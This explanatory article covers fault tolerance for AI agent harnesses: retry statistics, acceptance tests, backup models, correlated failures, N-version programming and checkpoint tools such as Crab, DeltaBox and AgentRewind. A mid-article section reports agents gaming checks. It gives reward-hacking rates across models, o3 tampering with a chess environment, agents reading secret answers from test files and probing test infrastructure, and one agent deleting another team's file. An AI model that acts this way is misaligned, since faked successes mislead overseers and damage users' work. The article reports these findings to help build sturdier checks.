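Running a failed agent again can fix a failure caused by an unlucky choice, because random sampling may lead the agent to choose differently. The retry uses the same task description, tools and model, so it can't supply something the agent needed but lacked, such as a fact or a clear instruction.

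The same agent can fail intermittently on some tasks and every time on others. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash made every decision correctly in at least one of three attempts on 26 of 48 tasks in a category labelled "go", and did so in all three on 15. On the other 11, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. It failed all three attempts on all 18 tasks in a category labelled "divert". Of the 13 agents tested, 11 had no "divert" task that they got right every time.

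The refund agent's mistake could be of either kind. If the customer wrote "the kettle arrived cracked" and the agent chose the coffee machine, a second run would probably get it right. If the customer wrote only "the machine arrived cracked", the model may choose the coffee machine in nine runs out of ten, so the agent should ask the customer which item was damaged. The second kind seems common, since a restore would have replayed the fault in more than half of Wang and colleagues' failed runs.

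A single average success rate hides the difference. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks. It succeeds half the time on 60 of them and never on the other 40, so one run of each solves 30 on average. Someone who knew only this 30% might treat every retry as a fresh 30% chance, and expect five tries to solve

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the tasks.

The actual figure is

0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 58%,

and no number of tries can raise it above 60%. The same error arises whenever some tasks are harder than others. If *p* is the agent's chance on a particular task, the right prediction for *k* tries is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ over all the tasks. For two or more tries, that average is always lower than the result of putting the average *p* into the formula, unless *p* is the same for every task.

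Each failure also lowers the chance that the next try will work, because it is evidence that the task is one of the 40 the agent can't do. After the first round, 70 tasks remain unsolved. The agent can do 30 of these and will solve 15 on the second try, a success rate of 21% (15/70). After four failures, the chance is down to 4%. At that point the harness should change something, for instance by adding information or giving the task to a different model.

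### Retrying until the check passes

These calculations assume that the harness correctly detects when the agent has succeeded. In practice, it relies on an acceptance test, a check that determines whether a result is used or discarded. The test might be a set of software tests or a second model acting as a judge, and it will sometimes accept a bad result.

If an agent can't do a task, and the check on its work wrongly passes 10% of bad results, there is a 10% chance that the harness accepts a wrong answer after one try. If the harness keeps retrying until something passes, and the check's errors are independent, that chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% after five tries, because each retry gives the agent another chance to produce a wrong answer that the check misses.

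The same check does a lot of damage in the earlier example of 100 tasks. Assume that it passes every correct result and 10% of wrong ones, and that the harness stops working on a task as soon as a result passes:

| Try | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Total | 53.5 | 21.7 |

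Among the results the harness accepts on the fourth try or later, more are wrong than correct. The overall share of accepted results that are wrong rises from 19% with one try to 29% with five. Retrying is still worthwhile if a wrong result is easy to spot and fix later, but for refunds the shop would do better to stop after two or three tries and give the task to an employee.

A better check would also help. To keep the risk of accepting a bad result on an impossible task at 10% over five tries, the check could pass only about 2% of bad results each time. The harness should at least record how many attempts came before the accepted one, because a result that passed on the fifth try deserves more suspicion than one that passed on the first.

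Tandem's systems had much less of this problem. The backup process repeated the work with a program that was correct in nearly all conditions, so a retry that finished had usually done the job properly. An agent may take a different approach on each retry, and some approaches pass the check without doing the task.

### Agents that exploit the check

The 10% in this example is for accidental errors by the check, but agents also find ways to get a task marked as done without doing it properly. Researchers call this cheating or reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often this happens across 20 models. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

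Rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan reports 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates are imprecise because each variant of a scenario had only five runs. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also counts behaviour that has little to do with fooling a check. For example, one agent was asked to free up space in a shared store of software builds and deleted a large file that another team was using.

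Even a fairly low rate of cheating adds up over repeated attempts. If an agent had an independent 8% chance of cheating on each attempt, it would have a 34% chance of cheating at least once in five. At 0.8%, the chance would be 4%. The real figures are probably lower because agents cheat more on some tasks than on others, and using an average rate across such tasks overstates the effect of repetition, as it does with success rates.

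Retrying may work worst on tasks that an agent can't do honestly. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which models had to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, never won a fair game, but it tampered with the game's environment in 88% of its runs. When a harness retries until a check passes, most of its later tries are on tasks that the agent can't do honestly.

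Making the check more accurate doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking exercises that require the agent to find a secret string. This check is close to perfect, since a wrong string fails. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the string from the test's own files. The honest pass rate was only 26.1%. The strictest instructions Kouremetis tried listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. They cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

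A harness could have a monitor read the whole run as well as the result. Britain's AI Security Institute did this in its cybersecurity tests, using a language model as the monitor. But the institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases.

Rejecting a cheat doesn't always prevent the next one. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. These agents were copying each other, not their own earlier attempts, but a harness that gives a restarted agent the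 full record of its last attempt may run a similar risk. It is probably safer to pass on the reason for the failure and leave out the rejected work.

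## What kind of backup should take over from a failed agent?

Once retries stop working, the harness can change the agent's input, switch to a different model, or hand the job to an ordinary program or a person. Each option resembles an older design, and most expose the backup to some of the conditions that made the first agent fail.

| Backup | Closest classical design | What it shares with the failed agent |
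|---|---|---|
| Same model, same context | Lockstep pair | The model, the task description and every wrong conclusion so far |
| Same model, fresh context | Persistent pair | The model and the task description |
| Different model | Recovery block, which tries alternative programs in turn | The task description and probably much of the training data |
| Simple program with proven limits | Simplex, which puts a simple controller behind a complex one | Very little, but it can do only a small part of the job |
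| Person | Operator | The task description |

### The same model again

Two processes running in lockstep hit the same bug at the same moment. Two copies of a model with the same context can diverge because of random sampling, but they start from the same wrong conclusions. If the refund agent's context already states that the coffee machine arrived cracked, a second copy is unlikely to check the complaint again.

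A fresh context removes that statement. The backup then resembles the one in a persistent pair, which starts with no memory of the earlier work. But the model may still misread the complaint in the same way. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how often such shared failures happen in programming. Twelve models each wrote several programs for 224 contest problems, and the researchers simulated majority votes among three or five programs. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. With a mixture of models, it achieved 44%. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed.

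### Recovery blocks and N-version programming

Brian Randell's group at Newcastle University worked out how to use a different program as a backup in the 1970s. Their 1975 paper introduced the recovery block, as Randell and Xu (2025) recount in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*. It works like this:

1. The system saves a checkpoint and runs the primary program.
2. An acceptance test checks the result. If the result passes, the system uses it.
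3. If the result fails, the system restores the checkpoint and runs an alternate, which is a different program for the same job.
4. The same test checks the alternate's result. If no alternate passes, the block reports an error.

The 1975 paper, which Randell (1978) reprinted as *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, addresses design faults left in the software as well as hardware faults. The alternate therefore has to be a different program.

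N-version programming runs several different programs for the same job side by side and takes the majority's answer. Avižienis, who helped invent it, notes that the same voting procedure works for any service, while a recovery block needs an acceptance test specific to each one. That makes voting attractive for agents, because nobody knows how to write an exact test of whether an agent has understood a complaint. But both designs work well only if the programs fail on different inputs.

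### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. Programs that passed 200 random tests were then run on a million more, and any difference from the output of a heavily tested reference program counted as a failure.

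Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

A program's overall score doesn't show how well it would back up a particular program. Version 20, written in California, failed on fewer than one input in a thousand, but those failures included all 323 inputs on which version 8, written in Virginia, failed. It would have been useless as a backup for version 8. But it never failed on the same input as version 9, so it would have been a perfect backup for that version.

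Some of the shared faults came from difficult parts of the problem. For instance, several programmers tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of 180 degrees, and forgot that an angle of zero also counts. Knight and Leveson had studied only one fairly small program. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but not that it never works.

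Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 tests, using five harnesses, models from several companies and three programming languages. Of these, 27 never failed in the million further tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

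Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, but the other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each, slightly above the average for single programs. In most of the groups that failed, two of the three programs probably shared the circle mistake and outvoted the third.

### A formula for shared failures

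Suppose that two agents each fail on a share *q* of tasks, and that a share β of those failures comes from causes that affect both. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. The chance that both agents fail on a task is about

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers the shared causes, and the second covers two unrelated failures on the same task. Dividing the result by *q* gives the chance that the backup fails when the primary already has. For agents that fail 5% of the time:

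| β | Both fail | Backup fails, given that the primary failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 1.6% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 3.0% | 61% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

Even a small β greatly increases the chance that both agents fail together. At β = 0.1, nine in ten failures have separate causes, yet this happens almost three times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

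*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that experiments can't justify assuming that redundant versions of life-critical software fail independently, because the failures are too rare to count. AI agents fail often enough for developers to measure how often a backup fails on the same tasks. An agent with a 5% failure rate will have failed on about 50 of 1,000 past tasks. If a candidate backup fails on 30 of those 50, then β, the share of the agent's failures that the backup repeats, is roughly 0.6, and the developers should look for a different backup.

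### Do different models make different mistakes?

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On the other, they did so 42% of the time, where random choice would give 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

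The 60% measures how often two wrong answers match. It is not a β of 0.6, because β depends on how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. Matching wrong answers matter most for voting, where they can form a majority.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, across 130 models, that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They compared models only with those from other developers and adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. In a recovery block that uses a model as its acceptance test, the primary, the alternate and the test could therefore all share the same misreading.

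Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, but newer models still tend to fail on the same problems. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail together on only about 2%, so studies of pairs can understate how often a whole group fails.

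Some results are more encouraging. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, the opposite of the trend Kim's and Goel's teams reported. The tasks may explain the difference, since a program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), five models' results on 500 calculation problems had correlations of 0.38 to 0.65, so their failures only partly overlapped.

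Often at least one model in a group has the right answer, but the harness has to select it. On a set of hard questions in Chen's study, the best single model scored 85%, while at least one of 15 models was right on 97%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested another group of 15 and found that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5% and a majority vote only 84.3%.

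This favours recovery blocks wherever a good acceptance test exists. If a program has to pass a thorough test suite, the harness can try one model after another and keep the first result that passes. Without such a test, the harness can't reliably identify the one model that got the answer right.

### Why more votes add so little

An agent that has misread a complaint keeps running and gives plausible answers. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, in which the faulty part may do anything, including sending different answers to different partners. Around 1980, they proved that a group of computers exchanging unsigned messages needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement when *f* of them have Byzantine faults.

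In a group of *n* members, *f* may never reply, so the group must be able to decide from *n* − *f* replies. But the silent members may be healthy and just slow, so *f* of those replies may still be wrong. The correct replies must outnumber the wrong ones, so *n* − 2*f* must be greater than *f*, which means *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

Four copies of an agent can therefore tolerate one faulty copy. But if an ambiguous complaint misleads all four, the number of faulty copies, *f*, is 4 and the group needs 13 members, nine of which must read the complaint correctly. More copies of the same model are unlikely to provide those nine.

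Errors that are only partly shared also limit the value of a vote. If the errors of *N* models have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is worth about as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between different small models on estimation questions, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.65 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.69. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that answer questions about images were worth between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters.

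For yes-or-no questions, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate that remains no matter how many models vote. If each model is wrong 5% of the time and the correlation in the formula is 0.6, the error rate can't fall below about 1.7%. That is a useful improvement, but a few models are enough to get most of it.

### What the backup should receive

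The overlap between two agents also depends on what the harness passes to the backup. Passing a full transcript resembles automatic checkpointing, in which the backup replays the saved messages. Passing a summary is closer to delta checkpointing, which sends only the changes. A backup that receives only the task is like the backup in a persistent pair.

Giving the backup the first agent's transcript saves the most work but also passes on the error. If the first agent's notes state that the coffee machine was damaged, a different model may accept this without checking the complaint. Sharing the transcript then raises β, even if the two models would normally make different mistakes. Handing over only the task avoids this, but the backup has to repeat all the correct work.

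Researchers don't yet seem to have compared these options directly for agents, but the timing of errors suggests that the harness should usually hand over little. In Zhao and colleagues' median failed run, only six steps came before the decisive error, and about ten more passed before trouble became visible. A backup that starts over has to repeat the six good steps, while one that receives the transcript keeps them but also reads about ten that contain the error or follow from it. The case for handing over more is stronger if the early steps would be slow to repeat, such as an hour of laboratory measurements.

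A summary can be a good compromise, but the failed agent shouldn't write it. It would probably present its wrong belief as a fact and leave out the evidence against it. The harness can build a safer summary from its own records of which tool calls took effect and what they returned. For the refund, the backup should receive the customer's original message, the reason for the stop and the record of the $400 payment, without which it might refund the customer a second time. It shouldn't receive the first agent's conclusion about which item was damaged.

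### Fallbacks simple enough to trust

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, backs up a complex component that engineers haven't proved correct with a simple one whose behaviour they can prove. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses a sorting program as an example. The fast, complicated program may contain bugs, so the system lets it rearrange the items but not add, remove or alter any. The system then checks that the items are in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slower program that engineers have proved correct sorts the items instead.

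Unlike the order of a list, a flight command is often impossible to check for correctness. Simplex therefore rejects only the commands that would take the aircraft into a state that the simple controller couldn't handle. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller uses methods from the older 747. The sophisticated main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can manage. Engineers call this general approach run-time assurance.

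A similar check would suit the refund agent. A simple program can't determine whether a refund is right, but it can check whether the shop could easily reverse the action. A change to the shop's own database would pass, but the harness should hold a $400 payment for an employee because the shop couldn't easily reverse it.

The fallback can be simple. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between two programs disconnected the flap controls, and the crew had backup procedures for landing safely without them. An agent's harness can refuse a request, freeze an order, or restore the last version of a website that a person approved. Developers can test such simple programs thoroughly, but they must also keep the programs out of the agent's reach, because Sha's design works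 only if faults in the complex component can't corrupt the simple one.

These fallbacks limit the damage, but they don't complete the task. Freezing an order protects the shop's money, but the customer is still waiting for $40. Sha's slow sorting program could do all the work of the fast one, but open-ended tasks rarely have a simple substitute like that. No simple program can complete a half-written research report, although stopping work on it does no harm. Stopping an agent that is trying to find out why a hospital's booking system has crashed leaves the hospital without a working booking system. Freezing everything might make matters worse if the agent is halfway through moving the patient records.

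In such cases, a person has to take over, but people aren't a proven fallback either. Sha treats them as components that nobody can verify. One of Sha's examples is a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves painkillers, which has to stay safe however the patient uses the button. Even Tandem's administrators, whose care impressed Gray, reported 41 critical mistakes in over 1,300 system-years. Gray recommended that any interface that asks an operator to act should be simple, consistent and tolerant of mistakes.

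People can misread an ambiguous complaint as models can, but they can often get information that neither agent had. An employee who takes over the refund can ask for the damaged item back and see whether it is a kettle or a coffee machine.

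## What must a checkpoint of an agent save?

An employee or model that takes over a refund from an agent needs a good state to start from, and the harness can restore only what it has saved. At Tandem, the primary process copied its memory to the backup, and the system used the transaction log to restore the database. An agent's state is spread over more places, and most tools save the state from only some of them.

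### Four parts of an agent's state

- The context includes the refund agent's conclusion that the coffee machine arrived cracked.
- The workspace is everything local that the agent works on: files, databases, and running programs with their memory. For the shop, it includes the order database.
- The harness's own records show how far the task has got, which tool calls have finished, what a person has approved and how much of the budget is left.
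- External services, such as the payment service and the customer's email provider, hold state that the harness can sometimes read but can't restore.

Running programs are easy to overlook. If an agent starts a web server at step 5 and tests it at step 20, restoring the files brings back the server's code but does not restart the server.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when a checkpoint covers only some of these parts. After a rollback, the covered parts return to an earlier moment. The other local parts may keep their current state or start afresh, and the outside world stays as it is. Even a perfect copy of everything local can therefore conflict with the payment service's records, which still include the $400.

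### Parts saved at different moments

Suppose the refund agent has understood the complaint correctly this time. The harness saves the order database at 10:00:00, the agent marks the kettle as refunded at 10:00:04, and the harness saves the context at 10:00:08. The agent then crashes before paying, and the harness restores both copies. According to the context, the kettle is already marked, so the agent sends the $40, emails the customer and finishes. But the restored database shows no refund, and an employee who looks up the order may pay the customer again.

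A context older than the database also causes problems. If the context was saved at 10:00:00 and the database at 10:00:08, the restored agent looks up the order and finds a refund that it has no record of making. It may tell the customer that the money is on its way, although nobody has sent it.

In both cases, each copy was accurate when the harness saved it, but the two copies record states that never existed at the same time. Wu, Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that removes malware from a code repository, scans the result and records that it is clean. If a rollback restores the infected files but keeps the agent's later context, the agent may release the malware as verified software.

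K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport showed in 1985 how to avoid such combinations when several processes exchange messages. They call a set of saved states consistent if every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. For example, the shop might split its work between a triage agent, which reads complaints, and a payment agent. If the payment agent's state was saved after it received the instruction "refund $40", but the triage agent's state was saved before it sent that instruction, the triage agent will send it again after both are restored.

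Their algorithm relies on messages between any two processes arriving in the order in which the sender sent them:

1. One process saves its own state, then sends a marker to every process it can send messages to, before it sends anything else.
2. When a process receives its first marker, it immediately saves its own state and sends markers of its own.
3. If a message arrives after a process has saved its state but before the sender's marker, the process saves that message too, because it was in transit.

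A message that the triage agent sends after saving its state always arrives after the marker. By then the payment agent has saved its own state, so that saved state can't contain the message. The third step keeps instructions in transit from being lost, and no process has to stop working.

A single agent can use a simpler method, because its harness can wait for a moment when nothing is in transit. This happens between turns, when the last tool call has returned and the agent is waiting for the model's next decision. The sandbox described in *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves files and process memory together at this point. When it rolls back, it restores both before letting the agent continue. But a long tool call, such as a ten-minute test run, delays the next checkpoint until it finishes.

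### The domino effect

Agents that save checkpoints without coordinating can lose far more work than the failure itself destroyed. Suppose the triage agent saves its state at minutes 0, 4 and 8, and the payment agent at minutes 0, 2 and 6. They send each other messages throughout, and the triage agent fails at minute 9.

1. The triage agent returns to minute 8, which cancels a message it sent half a minute later.
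2. The payment agent has already acted on that message, so it returns to minute 6. This cancels a reply it sent at minute 7.
3. The triage agent's state at minute 8 depends on that reply, so it goes back to minute 4, cancelling a message from minute 5.
4. The payment agent returns to minute 2, cancelling a message from minute 3.
5. The triage agent returns to minute 0, cancelling its message from minute 1, and the payment agent has to follow.

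Both agents have lost all their work. Randell's 1975 paper on recovery blocks called this the domino effect. The paper proposed preventing it with a "conversation", in which a group of processes save their states on entry, exchange messages only with each other, and leave only when all have passed their acceptance tests.

With ordinary programs, engineers can often keep one program's rollback from forcing others to roll back by saving and replaying every message, as in automatic checkpointing. An agent may respond differently to the same messages the second time, so after a crash a harness can feed it the model's recorded replies. Replaying those replies doesn't help if the triage agent misread a complaint, because its messages were wrong and the payment agent has to undo whatever it did based on them.

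### What current tools save

Wu, Li and colleagues examined 12 checkpoint systems for agents. Some restore only the records of the framework, the software library developers use to build the agent. Others restore project files, and a few restore a whole sandbox with its running programs. Anthropic, Cursor and Google document similar limits, as does UK AISI in *Agent Checkpointing*, the manual page for the testing framework Inspect. The Linux tool CRIU saves running programs to disk, and Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) build on it in *Crab* to save whole sandboxes.

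| Tool | What it saves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | Files, running programs |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs, agents' memory | Files, running programs |
| Google ADK | State and artifacts of one session | State shared across an app or a user's sessions |
| Claude Code | The conversation, and files changed with its editing tools | Files changed by shell commands or by most subagents |
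| Cursor (July 2025) | The agent's changes to the code | Changes that people make by hand |
| Inspect | The agent's messages, chosen folders, event history | Running programs and their memory |
| CRIU | Running programs and their memory | The contents of files |
| Crab | The conversation, files, running programs | Anything outside the sandbox |
| DeltaBox | Project files, running programs and their memory | Files outside the project |

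None of these tools can restore an external service.

Rewinding Claude Code to a checkpoint generally won't restore files that a shell command changed. This gap matters because agents do much of their work through shell commands. In the runs that Wu, Chang and colleagues recorded on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 60.4% of tool calls ran a shell command, though many of those only read files. Anthropic advises users to keep using version control, such as Git, alongside checkpoints.

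Several products also let users create the mismatches that consistent snapshots prevent. Claude Code lets users restore the code, the conversation or both. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, rewinding the files does not rewind the conversation, so the agent's context still describes edits that no longer exist. On the programming platform Replit, a rollback reverts the code but leaves the database unchanged unless the user asks to revert it too. Google warns developers not to rewind a session that is still active, because its system updates state, artifacts and event records separately instead of in one transaction. Partial restores can be useful to a person who wants to keep a good discussion and discard bad code, if someone tells the agent what has changed.

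A saved state can also be invalid. Khan (2026) tested five frameworks in *Resume Means Resume* and found that LangGraph 1.2.9 saved state that broke the workflow's own rules about its form, and reported no error. A fail-fast harness would refuse to save such a state, since otherwise nobody learns of the problem until a restore. CrewAI 1.15.2 reran completed steps after a restore, although its documentation says it won't.

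### What complete checkpoints cost

Leaving out part of the state can make recovery much less reliable. Wu, Chang and colleagues took tasks that agents had already solved, crashed the sandbox once at a random point in each, and restored different amounts of state. On Terminal-Bench, restoring only the conversation gave a correct result on 8% to 13% of tasks, depending on the agent. Restoring the files as well raised this to between 28% and 42%. Crab, which also restored running programs, reached 100%. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software, restoring the conversation and files was enough to reach 100%, because those tasks rarely depend on a running program.

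These runs replayed recorded model replies, so the agents couldn't adapt to what was missing. In a smaller test on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, with only the conversation restored, a live model recovered in 28% of cases, compared with 6% in replay. But with the files restored too, the live model recovered in 34% of cases, compared with 48% in replay. Agents that noticed missing state sometimes tried to repair it and made things worse.

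A full checkpoint is slow mainly because it saves running processes as well as files. In Crab, saving the files took roughly 20 to 100 milliseconds, while saving the processes took 0.7 to 1 second. Checkpoints take longer when many agents share a machine. Saving 64 processes at the same time, each with a gigabyte of memory, took 47 seconds. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, a full checkpoint after every turn made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long, which was worse than restarting crashed tasks from the beginning.

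Crab avoids most of this work by checking what each turn changed. A command that runs a script may change anything or nothing, so Crab monitors the resulting calls to the operating system instead of relying on the command itself. Up to 87% of turns left no lasting change, and Crab skipped them. For the others, it saves while the agent waits for the model, and if the model replies first, it holds the reply until the save finishes. Even with one crash per task, runs took at most 1.9% longer than runs with no crashes and no checkpoints.

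When the agent runs inside the sandbox, Crab doesn't save the agent's memory every turn, because that memory changes constantly. A restored agent may therefore be a turn or more behind its files. Crab answers the agent's repeated requests with the recorded replies, without carrying out the actions again, until the agent has caught up.

DeltaBox makes each checkpoint cheaper by saving only what has changed. In the coding runs that Dong and colleagues measured, an average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files and puts an empty one on top for later changes, so going back means switching layers. It keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process in memory and starts a new process from that copy when it has to restore. The average times on the same coding tasks were:

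| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then repeat every command | 313 ms | 14.2 s |
| CRIU with copies of the files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox (whole virtual machine) | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B (whole virtual machine) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

Such speed matters most for programs that try many alternatives and go back after almost every step. The refund agent could easily wait a second. The shop benefits more from making sure the saved parts match and deciding what the saved state includes. *Planarian* (2026), another research system, sets the boundary of the saved state at the agent's container, the isolated environment in which its commands run.

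### AgentRewind

Systems like Crab and DeltaBox can return an agent to an earlier state, but someone still has to decide when to go back and how far. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves that decision to the agent. It saves the context and the files together every time the model makes a decision. The agent has two extra tools, one that lists earlier checkpoints and one that returns to a chosen checkpoint with a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the files, removes everything after the checkpoint from the context and adds the note. It takes the earlier steps from its log instead of running them again.

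The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task had between 5 and 12 requirements, which a program checked in a fixed order. When an agent submitted its work, it learned only which requirement it had failed first. A run ended when the agent succeeded or failed the same requirement five times in a row. The comparison included agents that continued from wherever they were and agents that restarted from scratch with a record of earlier failures. The researchers also ran all three strategies on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

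| Strategy | 82 tasks, GPT-5.4 | 82 tasks, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Restart with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

The figures for the 82 tasks are averages of three runs. With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind's success rate had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, so the gain is much larger than the variation between runs. With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind's lead over restarting in tasks solved could be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench, AgentRewind solved four more tasks than continuing did.

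One task shows why going back partway can work better than continuing or restarting. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalogue a collection that included six deliberately damaged test files, which it had to leave unchanged. It had trouble with the catalogue step under all three strategies. The agent that continued ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. It later made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. Restarting brought the originals back each time but threw away the finished repairs, and none of 26 restarts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake with the setting, returned to the moment just before it, kept the repairs and completed the task.

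The researchers also tested AgentRewind with one component removed at a time, again with GPT-5.4. Success fell to 65.9% when it left the context as it was, to 51.2% without the note and to 43.9% when it didn't restore the files. The last two figures are lower than the 62.2% for agents that continued without a rollback. If AgentRewind doesn't restore the files, the agent has an old context and newer files, like the refund agent with its old context and newer database.

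These agents wrote their notes after an independent program had told them which requirement they had failed, so the value of the note need not conflict with the advice that a failed agent shouldn't write the summary for its successor. The refund agent would have no independent feedback, and its note could simply repeat that the coffee machine was broken.

In another experiment, the researchers retried 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure, starting each from exactly the same state. Agents that could only continue solved 8% of them, while agents that could also rewind solved 30%.

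AgentRewind has two limits that matter for other uses. The first is that it restores only files in the workspace, not running programs, network requests or changes in external services. It also doesn't restore some file state, including most permission settings and the history of a Git repository at the top level of the workspace. The second limit is that it relies on outside validation to detect that a run has stalled. In the tests, a reliable program rejected bad work and gave a reason, whereas agents that have to notice their own mistakes often miss them. If a shop installed AgentRewind without a good check on refunds, its agent would seldom roll back a bad refund decision because it would often miss the mistake.

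### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints take time, and infrequent ones mean repeating more work after a failure. John Young worked out the best compromise in 1974. Let *C* be the time a checkpoint takes, *M* the mean time between failures and *T* the time between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the running time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so it costs *T*/2 of repeated work once every *M*. The total share of time lost is about

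*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*),

which is smallest when the two terms are equal:

*T* = √(2*CM*).

If a checkpoint takes 2 seconds and the agent fails once an hour, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 2 × 3,600) = 120 seconds. Saving checkpoints and redoing lost work then each take about 1.7% of the time. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, the total time lost would rise from 3.3% to 8.7%.

For an agent, *M* has to account for mistakes that call for a rollback as well as crashes. If these failures happen every ten minutes, the interval between checkpoints shrinks to 49 seconds. Faster checkpoints also shorten the interval. If a checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds, as in DeltaBox, and the agent fails once an hour, the interval is about 9 seconds. If the save runs entirely while the agent waits for the model, the harness may as well save after every turn that changes something. Inspect saves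 after every 500,000 tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) by default, which suits long test runs better than an agent that changes a customer's order every few seconds.

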